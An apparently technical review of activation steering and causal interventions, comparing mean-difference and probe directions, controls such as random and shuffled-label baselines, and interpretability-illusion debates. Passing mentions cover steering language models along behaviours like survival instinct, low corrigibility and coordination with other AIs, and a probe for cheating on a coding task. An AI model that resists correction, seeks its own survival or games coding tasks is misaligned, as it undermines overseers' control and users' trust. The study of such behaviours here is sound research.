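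Asking the language model to include the concept worked best. An ordinary image classifier doesn't take instructions, so the relevant alternatives to class directions for correcting one are retraining it and editing its weights.

### Which construction steers best?

Im and Li compared constructions in theory and in experiments. They start from pairs of activations, h₊ for a text that shows the behaviour and h₋ for one that doesn't, and look for the vector v that minimises the average of

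‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖².

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = E(h₊ − h₋), the mean difference. This holds for any distribution of pairs with finite means. Adding the mean difference to the negative activations brings them as close as possible, on average, to their positive partners. But the formula doesn't account for the model's later layers, so this vector may not be the one that changes the output most.

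Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance. Applied to the differences between paired activations, it can miss the shift between them because it first subtracts the mean difference. If every positive activation equals its partner plus the same vector, the differences have no variance, so PCA can't recover the vector, but averaging the differences recovers it exactly.

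Im and Li tested the constructions on Llama 2-7B-Chat, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. They used validation questions to choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3. The table gives the average probability of the target answer after steering. The last two columns show how this probability changed, in percentage points, on questions where the model had favoured the target answer before steering.

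| Behaviour | Mean difference | Classifier weights | Change with mean difference | Change with classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9% | 41.7% | −9.1 | +8.8 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 85.7% | 79.5% | −44.4 | +10.7 |
| One-box tendency (a decision puzzle) | 65.1% | 54.0% | −6.6 | +12.4 |
| Refusal | 87.5% | 79.2% | −33.5 | +2.6 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9% | 40.3% | −20.8 | +1.4 |
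| Survival instinct | 61.7% | 43.1% | −53.3 | +7.4 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8% | 55.8% | −24.0 | +9.8 |

The mean difference ranked first for every behaviour, while PCA of the differences reached only 36.2% to 64.5%. For open answers, however, the mean difference had the largest effect for only four behaviours. The classifier weights had the largest effect for three, including corrigibility, where the weights' effect on a ten-point scale was 7.6, compared with 2.3.

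The vectors also differed in length. Im and Li scaled the classifier weights to the standard deviation of the activations along them, and they note that the resulting vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter. The PCA vectors had length 1. Im and Li multiplied the vectors by at most 3, so some of the steps may have been too short, and the table reflects differences in length as well as direction.

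Fan and colleagues' results also suggest that length matters. In two of their three models, probe weights needed a multiplier about 20 times larger than the mean difference did. When each method had its own range of strengths, probe weights succeeded slightly more often than the mean difference in two models and less often in the third. These averages cover different ranges, so they don't establish which direction is better. In AxBench, where the scale of each step depended on the method's own activations, the probes still did much worse.

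The last two columns of the table show a drawback of the mean difference. Im and Li explain that the vector is designed to move negative activations onto positive ones, with no constraint to keep already positive activations in place. Adding it to those activations moves them beyond the region of positive activations. The probability of the target letter can then fall because the other letter or some third token becomes more likely.

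A step at a classifier's last layer that raises the target class's margin over every other class can't change a correct prediction of the target, but a step at an earlier layer might. A gate like Kim and Do's would help with this problem in language models too.

### Which predictors should carry over to classifiers?

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector will steer. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each activation difference and the mean difference, s. If all the differences have the same length r, this average equals ‖s‖/r, because their components along s average to ‖s‖. Differences that point in many directions partly cancel, which makes s short and the agreement low.

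The other is how well the two groups separate along s. Braun and colleagues measure this by the discriminability index,

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the groups' average positions along s and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement and higher d′ both went with larger effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. For the hardest behaviours, many of the individual differences were close to perpendicular to s.

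Even in language models, directional agreement does not always predict how well steering works. In Braun's thesis, prompts that began with an instruction produced much more consistent differences than prompts that differed only in the final letter, but the resulting vectors steered no better. An instruction may add the same shift to every difference, whether or not that shift affects the answer. High agreement is therefore more informative for comparing behaviours with the same type of prompt than for comparing types of prompt.

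Another problem with using directional agreement for image classes is that it depends on how the examples are paired. In the earlier example, the activations have 2,048 numbers, each with variance 1, and the class means are 9 apart, so the classes separate almost perfectly along the mean difference (d′ = 9). But the difference between a random husky and a random malamute is about √(81 + 4,096) ≈ 65 long, so its cosine with the mean difference is only about 9/65 = 0.14. The agreement is low because of variation within each breed, most of which a linear head might ignore. Directional agreement should be more useful for paired images, such as the same photograph with and without a timestamp.

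Separability has a better theoretical case if it is measured along the head's own direction, w_t − w_s. If two classes have Gaussian scores with equal variance along this direction, and the boundary lies halfway between their means, then adding the full mean difference to every source activation gives a flip rate of Φ(d′/2). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the flip rate counts every shifted activation on the target side. In the two-cloud example, d′ is 3.33 along the head's direction, which gives the 95% found earlier. Along the mean difference, d′ is 2, which would wrongly give 84%.

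The formula also shows why d′ might predict little in an accurate classifier. Once d′ exceeds 5, the expected rate is already above 99%, so further separation can hardly improve it. Differences between class pairs would then come from other causes, such as a third class that overtakes the target or nonlinear layers that cancel the step. *Decodable but Not Actionable* reports that language models' representations separated the classes, but steering along the mean difference rarely produced the target class.

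Fan and colleagues predict steering outcomes differently. They generate up to six steered tokens, run the unsteered model on the same text, and compare the activations of the two runs. A classifier trained on these comparisons sorted outcomes into under-steered, successful and over-steered, with an F1 score, averaged over the three groups, of about 0.7 for concepts not in its training data. For language models, this avoids having to generate long responses. It would be of little use for an image classifier, because running the head once already gives the final label.

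Braun and colleagues tested their two predictors only on Llama 2-7B-Chat with multiple-choice questions, not on image classifiers. The closest evidence from classifiers is indirect. Kim and Do got weaker results on textures and aerial scenes, which would fit the separability result if those classes overlap more, but they didn't measure d′ or directional agreement.

One could check directly whether d′ predicts flips with Herdt and Otero Baguer's shifting test, which covers thousands of class pairs in the same network. For each pair, one could measure d′ along the mean difference and along the gradient of the margin, choose a step size on half of the images, and record the flip rate on the other half. If d′ predicts flips only because similar classes are harder to separate, its correlation with the flip rate should be weaker among pairs whose means are equally far apart.

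## Which controls should a flipped label pass?

Moving along a class direction can flip a label for reasons that have little to do with the two classes. The step may be so long that many other directions would flip the label too, or the direction may push every image towards the target class, whatever its original class. Each control tests for one such explanation. Some controls are almost impossible to fail at the last layer, so passing them there is weaker evidence than passing them earlier in the network.

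### Random directions of equal length

The simplest control replaces the class direction with a random vector of the same length. Researchers can draw 2,048 numbers from a normal distribution, rescale the resulting vector, and add it to the representations of the same images. They then repeat this with perhaps 100 vectors. If the class direction flips far more labels than the random vectors do, the length of the step alone can't explain the flips.

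Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used random directions as a control for edits that move an item from one category to another, such as Paris from France to Germany. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the target category a higher probability than the source. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 0.56 for their directions and 0.0014 for random directions of the same length.

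At a classifier's last layer, such a contrast is nearly guaranteed because random directions are nearly perpendicular to w_t − w_s. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 1/45 for 2,048 dimensions. Reaching the boundary along a typical random direction therefore takes a step about 45 times longer than along the best direction, and half of all random directions lower the margin and never reach it. In the earlier example with class means 9 apart, the boundary is 4.5 from the source mean along the best direction but about 200 along a typical random one, which is three times the usual distance between two photographs.

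Even a poor class direction passes this test, because a cosine of only 0.2 with w_t − w_s is still nine times that of a typical random vector.

The same arithmetic affects how to read a significance score. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a difference-of-means direction with an effect 38.3 standard deviations above that of random directions. At a last layer with 2,048 dimensions, the best direction would score about 45 on this scale, and a direction with a cosine of 0.2 to it would score 9. The experiment edited layer 8 of 36, where this formula doesn't apply, so its score is more informative than the same score at the last layer. The direction was also poor at distinguishing the two tasks, with 54% accuracy compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

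Real activations hardly vary along most random directions, so a fairer control is a direction along which they vary about as much as they do along the tested one. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used random directions with variance within 20% of the tested direction's. Another simple option is the difference between the activations of two randomly chosen photographs.

### Shuffled labels

A stricter control is a direction computed in the usual way but from meaningless labels. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) based the significance test for their method, RCAV, on this idea.

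1. Compute the vector v for a concept, such as stripes, as in TCAV, but with images of other concepts in place of random ones.
2. Add αv to the activation of each image of class k, with α = 10, and record the change in the probability of k.
3. Compute the score S, which is the share of images for which the probability doesn't fall, minus 0.5.
4. Shuffle the concept labels, retrain the classifier and compute S again. Repeat this 500 times.
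5. The p-value is the share of shuffled runs in which S is at least as far from zero as the real score.

Pfau and colleagues tested whether textures influence the prediction "great white shark", a pairing they chose because the two seem unrelated. The shuffled-label test found a significant effect in 13% of cases. Comparing the score with random vectors instead raised this to 40%, and a t-test like the one in TCAV raised it to 93%. Correcting for the number of tests reduced the 13% to zero. It isn't certain that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so a few of these positives could be real.

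Shuffled labels are a harder control than random vectors because the directions they produce follow the natural variation in the data, including the variation between the classes. In the example with class means 9 apart and a variance of 1 in each of 2,048 numbers, pooling the two classes raises the variance along the line between their means from 1 to about 21. A difference of means from shuffled labels therefore has a typical cosine of about 0.10 with the true class direction, compared with 0.02 for a random vector.

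To test a class direction, one shuffles the labels of the husky and malamute photographs, recomputes the difference of means and rescales it to the original length. Without the rescaling, the shuffled directions could fail to flip the label only because they are short. With 1,000 photographs per class, their length in this example would be about 2 instead of 9. With 500 shuffles, the smallest p-value one can cautiously report is 1/501, or about 0.002. Testing 1,000 class pairs with the usual correction for multiple tests requires p-values below 0.00005, which takes about 20,000 shuffles.

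RCAV's score, like TCAV's, stops working at the last layer. Pfau and colleagues note that with a linear head, every direction scores 0.5 or −0.5. This holds exactly for the margin between two classes, but with more than two classes, a softmax probability can rise for some images and fall for others. If all the shuffled directions also score ±0.5, the p-value is 1 and no direction can pass. The flip rate at a fixed step, or the size of the change in margin, is a better measure at the last layer.

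Doumanoglou and colleagues use RCAV's test to decide which of their learned directions influence a vision network. They move activations along the encoding direction, whereas the original test used the classifier's weights.

Sakata and colleagues shuffled labels for a different purpose. They kept their directions fixed and shuffled which category counted as correct for each test item, which reduced accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B from 0.75 to 0.007. This shows that the directions identify particular categories, but because the test involved no edit, it doesn't show that moving a representation along them changes the model's prediction.

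### Directions between other classes

Suppose a step from husky to malamute turns huskies into malamutes. A step from basketball to malamute might do the same, because it also raises the malamute logit. In the idealised geometry of neural collapse, the two directions have a cosine of 0.5, and a husky at its class mean reaches the boundary with malamute after half a step along the first or a full step along the second. The basketball direction is therefore a much harder control to beat than a random vector.

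If moving the same distance along either direction flips equally many huskies, the experiment shows a way to raise the malamute score but nothing specific to the difference between the breeds. A direction between two unrelated classes, such as basketball and golf ball, has a cosine of zero with the husky-to-malamute direction in this geometry and should flip no huskies to malamute.

In a related test, Sakata and colleagues took the map that produces their directions in one domain, such as organisms, and used it to build directions in another, such as places. The maps still often identified the right category in the new domain, but edits succeeded far less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains.

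### New images and other step sizes

Reusing the same images to compute the direction, choose the step and count flips can bias the flip rate, so each task needs a separate set. Splitting the data by group is a harder test than splitting it at random. Sakata and colleagues, for example, fitted their maps for places on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. With dog photographs, one could keep all pictures of the same dog, or all those from the same website, in a single set.

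*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes an even harder test for language models. The experimenter moves an activation from one prompt into a matched prompt that calls for a different computation. The transfer succeeds only if it shifts the answer towards the first prompt's computation more than matched controls do.

A dose-response curve shows how the margin and the flip rate change with the step size. Pfau and colleagues measured the average change in probability for steps of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 in a network that detects cancer in tissue images. The change grew roughly in proportion to the step size between steps of 0.1 and 10, from 0.00002 to 0.002, and then grew fifteenfold, to 0.03, at a step of 100. If an effect appears only at steps many times longer than the distance between the class means, the edited activations are probably off-distribution.

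Reversing the step should reverse the effect, so subtracting the husky-to-malamute direction from the representations of malamute photographs should change their labels to husky. A general disturbance would lower the predicted class's score whether the direction was added or subtracted. Huang and Chang tested their counting network both ways. In early layers, copying an extra object's activation into a one-object image changed the count from 1 to 2, and copying the activation of an empty patch over one of two objects changed it from 2 to 1.

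For an edit at the last layer, the margin between two classes always changes steadily with the size of the edit, and reversing the edit reverses the change, even along a random direction. A steady dose-response curve and a reversal of sign are therefore useful controls only when nonlinear layers follow the edit.

### Does removing the direction remove the label?

Adding a direction tests sufficiency, meaning whether more of it is enough to produce the target label. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, explain face classifiers with the probability of sufficiency,

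P(label becomes t after do(c = 1), given that c = 0 and the label is not t).

Here c is a concept, such as a smile, that they change in the image itself. The flip rate has the same form, with the step αv in place of the concept. It therefore measures the sufficiency of the step, which equals that of the concept only if the step represents the concept accurately.

Ablation tests whether a direction v is necessary for a label, for example by removing the component along v from the representations of photographs labelled "malamute" and counting how many lose the label. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports that ablating a probe's direction changed a language model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The behaviour changed on 12.1% of statements after removal of the 16 sparse autoencoder features that both the probe and the model used most, and on 0.7% after removal of 16 random features. In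 contrast, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, found that probes could predict many properties of the puzzles but their directions had no special causal role compared with random ones.

Addition and ablation can also give different results within one model. In an informal 2026 experiment, adding some directions to the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, changed how often it cheated on a coding task. A probe could also distinguish cheating responses from honest ones, but subtracting the probe's direction during generation barely reduced cheating. Averaged across three settings, the cheating rate changed by 0 percentage points when one model graded the responses and by −9 when another did, and most of that drop came from a single setting. Each setting had only 30 to 50 responses, so the experiment could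 have missed a moderate effect.

Such a null result doesn't show that the model can do without the information, because the information may remain along other directions. In Jiang's example, an activation holds the same value twice, h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still recover y. The prediction also survives if the head uses the second copy, even though the head depends on y. If the head uses the first copy instead, the prediction fails while y is still available.

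In networks trained on simple tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, Jiang ablated a probe's direction and trained a new probe on the result. The new probe matched the original probe's accuracy in every case checked. Yet on the bracket task, the ablation reduced the networks' own accuracy by close to a third. The size of the drop therefore cannot establish whether a network needs the information that the probe decodes.

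Jiang's alternative is iterative nullspace projection, an existing method that trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting all of these directions lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained language models by 71% and 89%, while deleting random subspaces of the same dimension lowered it by less than 3%. The random comparison is necessary because deleting many directions does damage by itself. In one of the pretrained models, ablating a single direction had lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. The method leaves nonlinear traces of the information in place.

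In the two-cloud example, removing the component of the last-layer activations along the ideal head's weight difference makes the margin −5.56 for every activation, so the head labels everything as the source class. A new probe can still classify 68% of the activations correctly from what remains. The ablation therefore proves that this head depends on the direction, but not that the direction held all the information about the class.

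Before ablating a probe's direction, one should also check that activations vary along it. Probes trained on standardised activations can give large weights to activation coordinates that barely vary. Removing such a direction changes almost nothing, even if the head uses it. Jiang disregards single-direction ablations when the activations have less than three times as much energy along the direction as along random directions.

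### Side effects on other classes

A specific edit changes the intended prediction and leaves others alone. To measure this, Sakata and colleagues applied each edit to an item from a third category that the model had classified correctly. An edit meant to move items from France to Germany, for instance, should leave an item in Spain where it is. The side effect is the share of these items that the model then gets wrong. They report the following results for Llama 3.1 8B:

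| Construction of the directions | Success on the intended edit | Side effect on third categories |
|---|---|---|
| Sakata and colleagues' method | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Support vector machine | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Average activation of each category | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The averages have the fewest side effects, but they also move the intended predictions least. Dividing the side effect by the success rate gives about 0.38 for both the averages and Sakata and colleagues' method, and 0.54 for the support vector machine. It would be fairer to adjust the step sizes until all three methods had the same success rate, and then compare their side effects.

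The success rates also count an edit as successful if it puts the target category ahead of the source, even if a third category comes first. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, the target came first among all the answer choices in 31.1% of cases after the edit, up from 1.0% before it.

Some related predictions should stay the same for the edited item too. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to China, the model should still place it in Asia. Sakata and colleagues' directions changed the country in 42% of such cases and preserved the continent in 85%. The category averages preserved the continent in 87% but changed the country in only 29%. The preservation rate is meaningful only alongside how often the edit changes the country, because an edit that does nothing would preserve everything.

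For a step from husky to malamute, the corresponding checks are whether the classifier still assigns most of the probability to dog breeds after the edit, and whether the same step leaves its predictions for photographs of beagles and basketballs unchanged. Under neural collapse, half a step flips a husky at its class mean, and a full step brings a basketball at its class mean to a tie with malamute. Without a gate, only steps between these two lengths flip the huskies and leave the other classes' predictions unchanged.

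### The judgement or the answer symbol?

An edit can also change the answer without changing the judgement behind it. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this with cross-encoding evaluation in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* They asked four language models whether an action was taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They computed the steering vectors with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then froze the vectors and reassigned the letters.

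Suppose A now stands for expected, and C, the old letter for expected, now stands for normal. A vector meant to move the answer from taboo to expected should favour A if it changes the judgement, but C if it only favours the old letter. The table shows how far steering moved the log-likelihood margin towards the target's old letter and towards the letter that now stands for it, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length.

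| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Movement towards the old letter | Movement towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The effect was larger on the old letter under every new assignment. The component of each vector along the directions to which the letters' logits were most sensitive accounted for 15.4% of the squared length but 96.3% of this effect. When Gao and colleagues computed the vectors from a position before the answer options appeared, the effect on the old letter almost disappeared.

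In a larger test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options, however, steering followed the meaning more than the letter in one of the four models, Qwen. It did the same under all five new assignments on another dataset, in which models judged actions as bad, ok or good.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) found a similar problem when copying whole activations from one multiple-choice prompt to another. Copying produced the intended answer in 75.3% of pairs when both prompts labeled their options with the same letters, but in only 7.3% when the second prompt used numbers instead. In 44% of the pairs with a numbered second prompt, the model answered with a letter from the first prompt.

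An ordinary image classifier has no answer letters, and renumbering its classes changes nothing because each weight vector stays with its class. A closer counterpart to changing the answer letters is to keep the encoder and the class direction fixed and train new heads that give different answers for the same breeds. One head could output "yes" for malamutes and basketballs, and another for huskies and basketballs. Moving a husky's representation along the husky-to-malamute direction should then change the first head's answer from no to yes and the second's from yes to no.

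This test would catch the flaw in the earlier example, where an activation is zero for every real photograph but has a weight of 5 in the malamute score. A new head trained on real photographs with weight decay would give this activation almost no weight, so raising the activation would flip the original head's label but not the new head's.

The difference of means has an advantage in this test because, by Belrose's argument, every linear score that predicts the two classes better than a constant guess increases along it. For new two-class heads, only the size of the effect is therefore informative. Passing the test shows that the direction carries information about the breed that other heads can use, but not that the original head relies on it.

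### Matched changes to the photograph

The most direct comparison is with a change to the input itself. If two versions of a photograph differ in only one property, one can check whether editing the activation affects the classifier in the same way as changing the photograph.

Pfau and colleagues built such a test for their cancer network. They increased the contrast of cancerous tissue in the training images so that the network would learn to rely on contrast. They then changed the contrast of test images by a nearly invisible 3% and measured how much each prediction changed. For 92% of image pairs, RCAV correctly predicted which of the two images was more sensitive to contrast. TCAV, which uses only the gradient, was right for 45%, slightly worse than guessing.

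RCAV's figure was only 64% on pictures of clothes with different textures. Pfau and colleagues compared activations before and after each change and found that a single direction described texture changes less well than contrast changes at three of four layers. If the same change to the input moves different activations in different directions, no single vector can reproduce its effect on all of them.

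Wang and Lu compare the sizes of the two effects. If x is the original image, x′ the same image without a cue, and h̃ the edited activation, their score is

W = (z_c(x) − z_c(h̃)) / (z_c(x) − z_c(x′)),

where z_c is the logit of the originally predicted class. They use only pairs in which removing the cue clearly lowers this logit. A score near 1 means that the internal edit reproduces the effect of removing the cue.

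The same ratio, computed with margins, can show that an edit is too strong. Suppose removing snow from a husky photograph moves the margin towards malamute by 2, while subtracting a snow direction moves it by 6. Both may flip the label, but the internal edit has three times the effect of changing the photograph. Wang and Lu also compare the probabilities of all the classes, which can reveal changes that don't show up in the predicted label.

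Matched images are easy to make for contrast, timestamps or backgrounds, but not for dog breeds. A generator can produce an approximate match, but a decoded image needs the round-trip check first. Even close agreement between the two effects doesn't prove that they share a mechanism.

### Which test supports which claim?

Gao and colleagues recommend matching the evidence for steering to the kind of control that researchers claim. For a flipped label, the tests support the following claims:

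| Test | Claim that a pass supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | The direction matters, not just the length of the step | Almost any class direction passes at the last layer |
| Shuffled labels | The effect depends on the real classes | RCAV's own score fails at the last layer |
| Directions between other classes | The effect is specific to this pair | Directions with the same target overlap |
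| Held-out images | The direction and step work on new images | Other kinds of image may respond differently |
| Dose-response curve | The effect grows steadily from small steps | Guaranteed for the margin at the last layer |
| Reversed step | The effect is not a general disturbance | Guaranteed for the margin at the last layer |
| Ablation of one direction | The prediction depends on this component | The same information may survive elsewhere |
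| Removal of all linearly readable information | The network needs the information | Nonlinear traces may remain |
| Side effects on other classes | The edit changes little else | An edit with no effect passes |
| New answer symbols or a new head | The direction carries information about the class | The original head may not rely on it |
| Matched change to the input | The edit has the same effect as a real change | Suitable image pairs are hard to make for many classes |

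## Can an intervention pass these controls and still mislead?

An edit can change a network's output as intended, on new inputs and far more often than random edits do, and still work through a mechanism that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. The clearest demonstrations come from experiments on language models in which a training procedure searches for the direction to edit. Some of the arguments based on these experiments also apply to class directions, but others hold only for directions found by such a search.

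### Swapping one variable inside a network

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a hypothesised algorithm. Suppose the algorithm adds two-digit numbers, and one of its steps records whether the units digits produce a carry. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. If we replace only that carry with the 0 from 18 + 11, the algorithm returns 81. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if overwriting some part of its activation has the same effect as overwriting the carry, for every pair of inputs.

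This operation, called an interchange intervention, runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies part of the source's activation into the base run, and compares the resulting output with the algorithm's. Interchange accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs agree.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which part to copy. In its simplest form it looks for a single direction v of length 1 and computes

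h̃ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts v to make the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

The swap resembles a step along a class direction, except that the two activations determine the step's size. It uses v twice, first to measure how far apart the activations are along v, and then to move one of them. If v points along the difference of means, and the base is a random husky photograph and the source a random malamute photograph, the average step is exactly μ_t − μ_s.

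### An effect assembled from two unrelated directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this double use can mislead. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x and computes the hidden values (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so it equals x and depends on x only through the third value. They call the first value disconnected because it contains x but has no effect on the output. They call the second dormant because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

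Take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, and swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their positions along v differ by 2.83, so the swap adds 2.83v = (2, 2, 0) to the base activation. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is now the source's number, as though the swap had replaced x. But the third value, which carries x in every ordinary run, is still 1. Swapping along either half of the mixture alone would have left the output unchanged, because the disconnected half doesn't affect the output and the dormant half is the same for both inputs.

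Makelov and colleagues then looked for this pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model is given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The correct next word is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names at two places in the same layer. The first was inside the MLP, a block that expands the activation to 3,072 numbers and compresses it back to 768, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions lie in the null space of the compression. The second was the residual stream, the running activation to which every block adds its output.

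They split each learned direction into its null-space and row-space parts and repeated the swap with each part. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each swap removed, and how many predictions it flipped. When a swap removed more than 100% of the difference, the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

| What they swapped | MLP: difference removed | MLP: flipped | Residual stream: difference removed | Residual stream: flipped |
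|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The residual stream has no exact null space, because each part of it is used by some later block. Makelov and colleagues instead used the dimensions that three attention heads important for this task do not use, which is why that null-space part still had a small effect.

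The MLP direction passed a held-out test on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. But most of its effect disappeared without its null-space part, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP learned. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect without its null-space part, and they regard it as faithful to the model's computation.

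### Is a null-space component a defect?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue first that the null-space test can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the small network, (0, 0, 1) is the obvious direction for x, but it isn't perpendicular to the null space. Its null-space part is (0, −0.4, 0.8) and its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the row-space part moves the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change from 1 to 5.

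That figure depends on leaving the row-space part at its original length of 0.45. A swap uses its vector twice, so the effect scales with the square of the vector's length. Rescaling the row-space part to length 1 restores the full effect, and the output is 5. The same happens with the row-space part of the misleading mixture, because a network with a single output has only one row-space direction, (0, 2, 1). The small network can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. In GPT-2, where the next matrix has 768 outputs, the test gave very different results for the two learned directions.

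Their broader argument is stronger. Real activations usually vary along null directions too, because nothing in training prevents it. A direction that describes this variation accurately will therefore often have a null-space component, so the component alone is not evidence of a spurious route. Makelov and colleagues also base their case for GPT-2 on the swap of the whole block and the random weights.

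Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence weak. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they interpret a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. The logit measure can reach about 50% when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by pointing out that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components that each remove half of the difference could together flip the prediction.

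The two groups also disagree about an experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a larger GPT-2 model replace one remembered fact with another, such as putting the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the effect vanished without the null-space part. They learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only force one particular answer. This criticism seems right for the facts experiment, but it doesn't apply to the name-order experiment, which used new sentences.

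A deeper difficulty, which both papers acknowledge, is that rotating the small network's coordinates turns the mixture into the direction that transmits x, and the other two axes into a disconnected and a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar rotation in a real transformer would mix the values of separate components, such as attention heads and MLPs, which do different jobs. The dispute is therefore partly about which parts of a network count as meaningful units.

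### Activations that real inputs don't produce

A dormant direction is one case of a wider problem, the off-distribution activation. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) begins with a geometric proof that swapping coordinates between activations can create such activations. If the activations of a class fill a disc of radius r around the origin, the rightmost point is (r, 0) and the top point is (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the top point gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every point that such swaps can produce.

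They then tested three methods on language models: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and using a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to swap. They measured the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points in one set would have to move to match another set. For all three methods, the edited activations were farther from natural ones than a second natural sample was. Grant and colleagues add that this doesn't make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

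Divergence in the null space of the next computation is harmless to many claims, since W(h + n) = Wh whenever Wn = 0. This null space can be large in image classifiers. ResNet-50's last layer maps 2,048 numbers to 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 dimensions have no effect on any logit. *Make it SING* found that moves in a classifier head's approximate null space hardly changed the logits, while random moves of the same length changed them noticeably. But a null-space change can still undermine a claim about an individual step inside the computation.

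The harmful kind activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues constructed an example with the difference of means. Activations have four numbers and feed three ReLU units, and the network predicts class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. Each class has two types of input:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
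| Class A, type 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, type 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, type 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, type 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, type 1, plus mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, type 2, plus mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of class A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the mean difference from B to A, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), flips both types of B. For type 1, the flip comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates. Before the ReLU, this unit averages −1.5 in class B and 0 in class A, so the shift adds 1.5. Type 1 starts at −1, above the class B average, so it ends at 0.5, higher than any natural value. This happens because the two classes differ in spread as well as in mean, which limits every constant shift.

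Grant and colleagues point out that both flips disappear if one projects the edited activations back onto the line segment between the two types of A. But type 2 of B had flipped through unit 1, which class A also uses. Its flip disappears because the projection lands on the mean of class A, a point the network doesn't classify as A. So when a class consists of separate clusters, this projection can remove flips that didn't depend on a silent unit.

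To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the variable values the edited activation should have, and call the average h_CL. The penalty is

½‖h̃ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(h̃, h_CL),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy.

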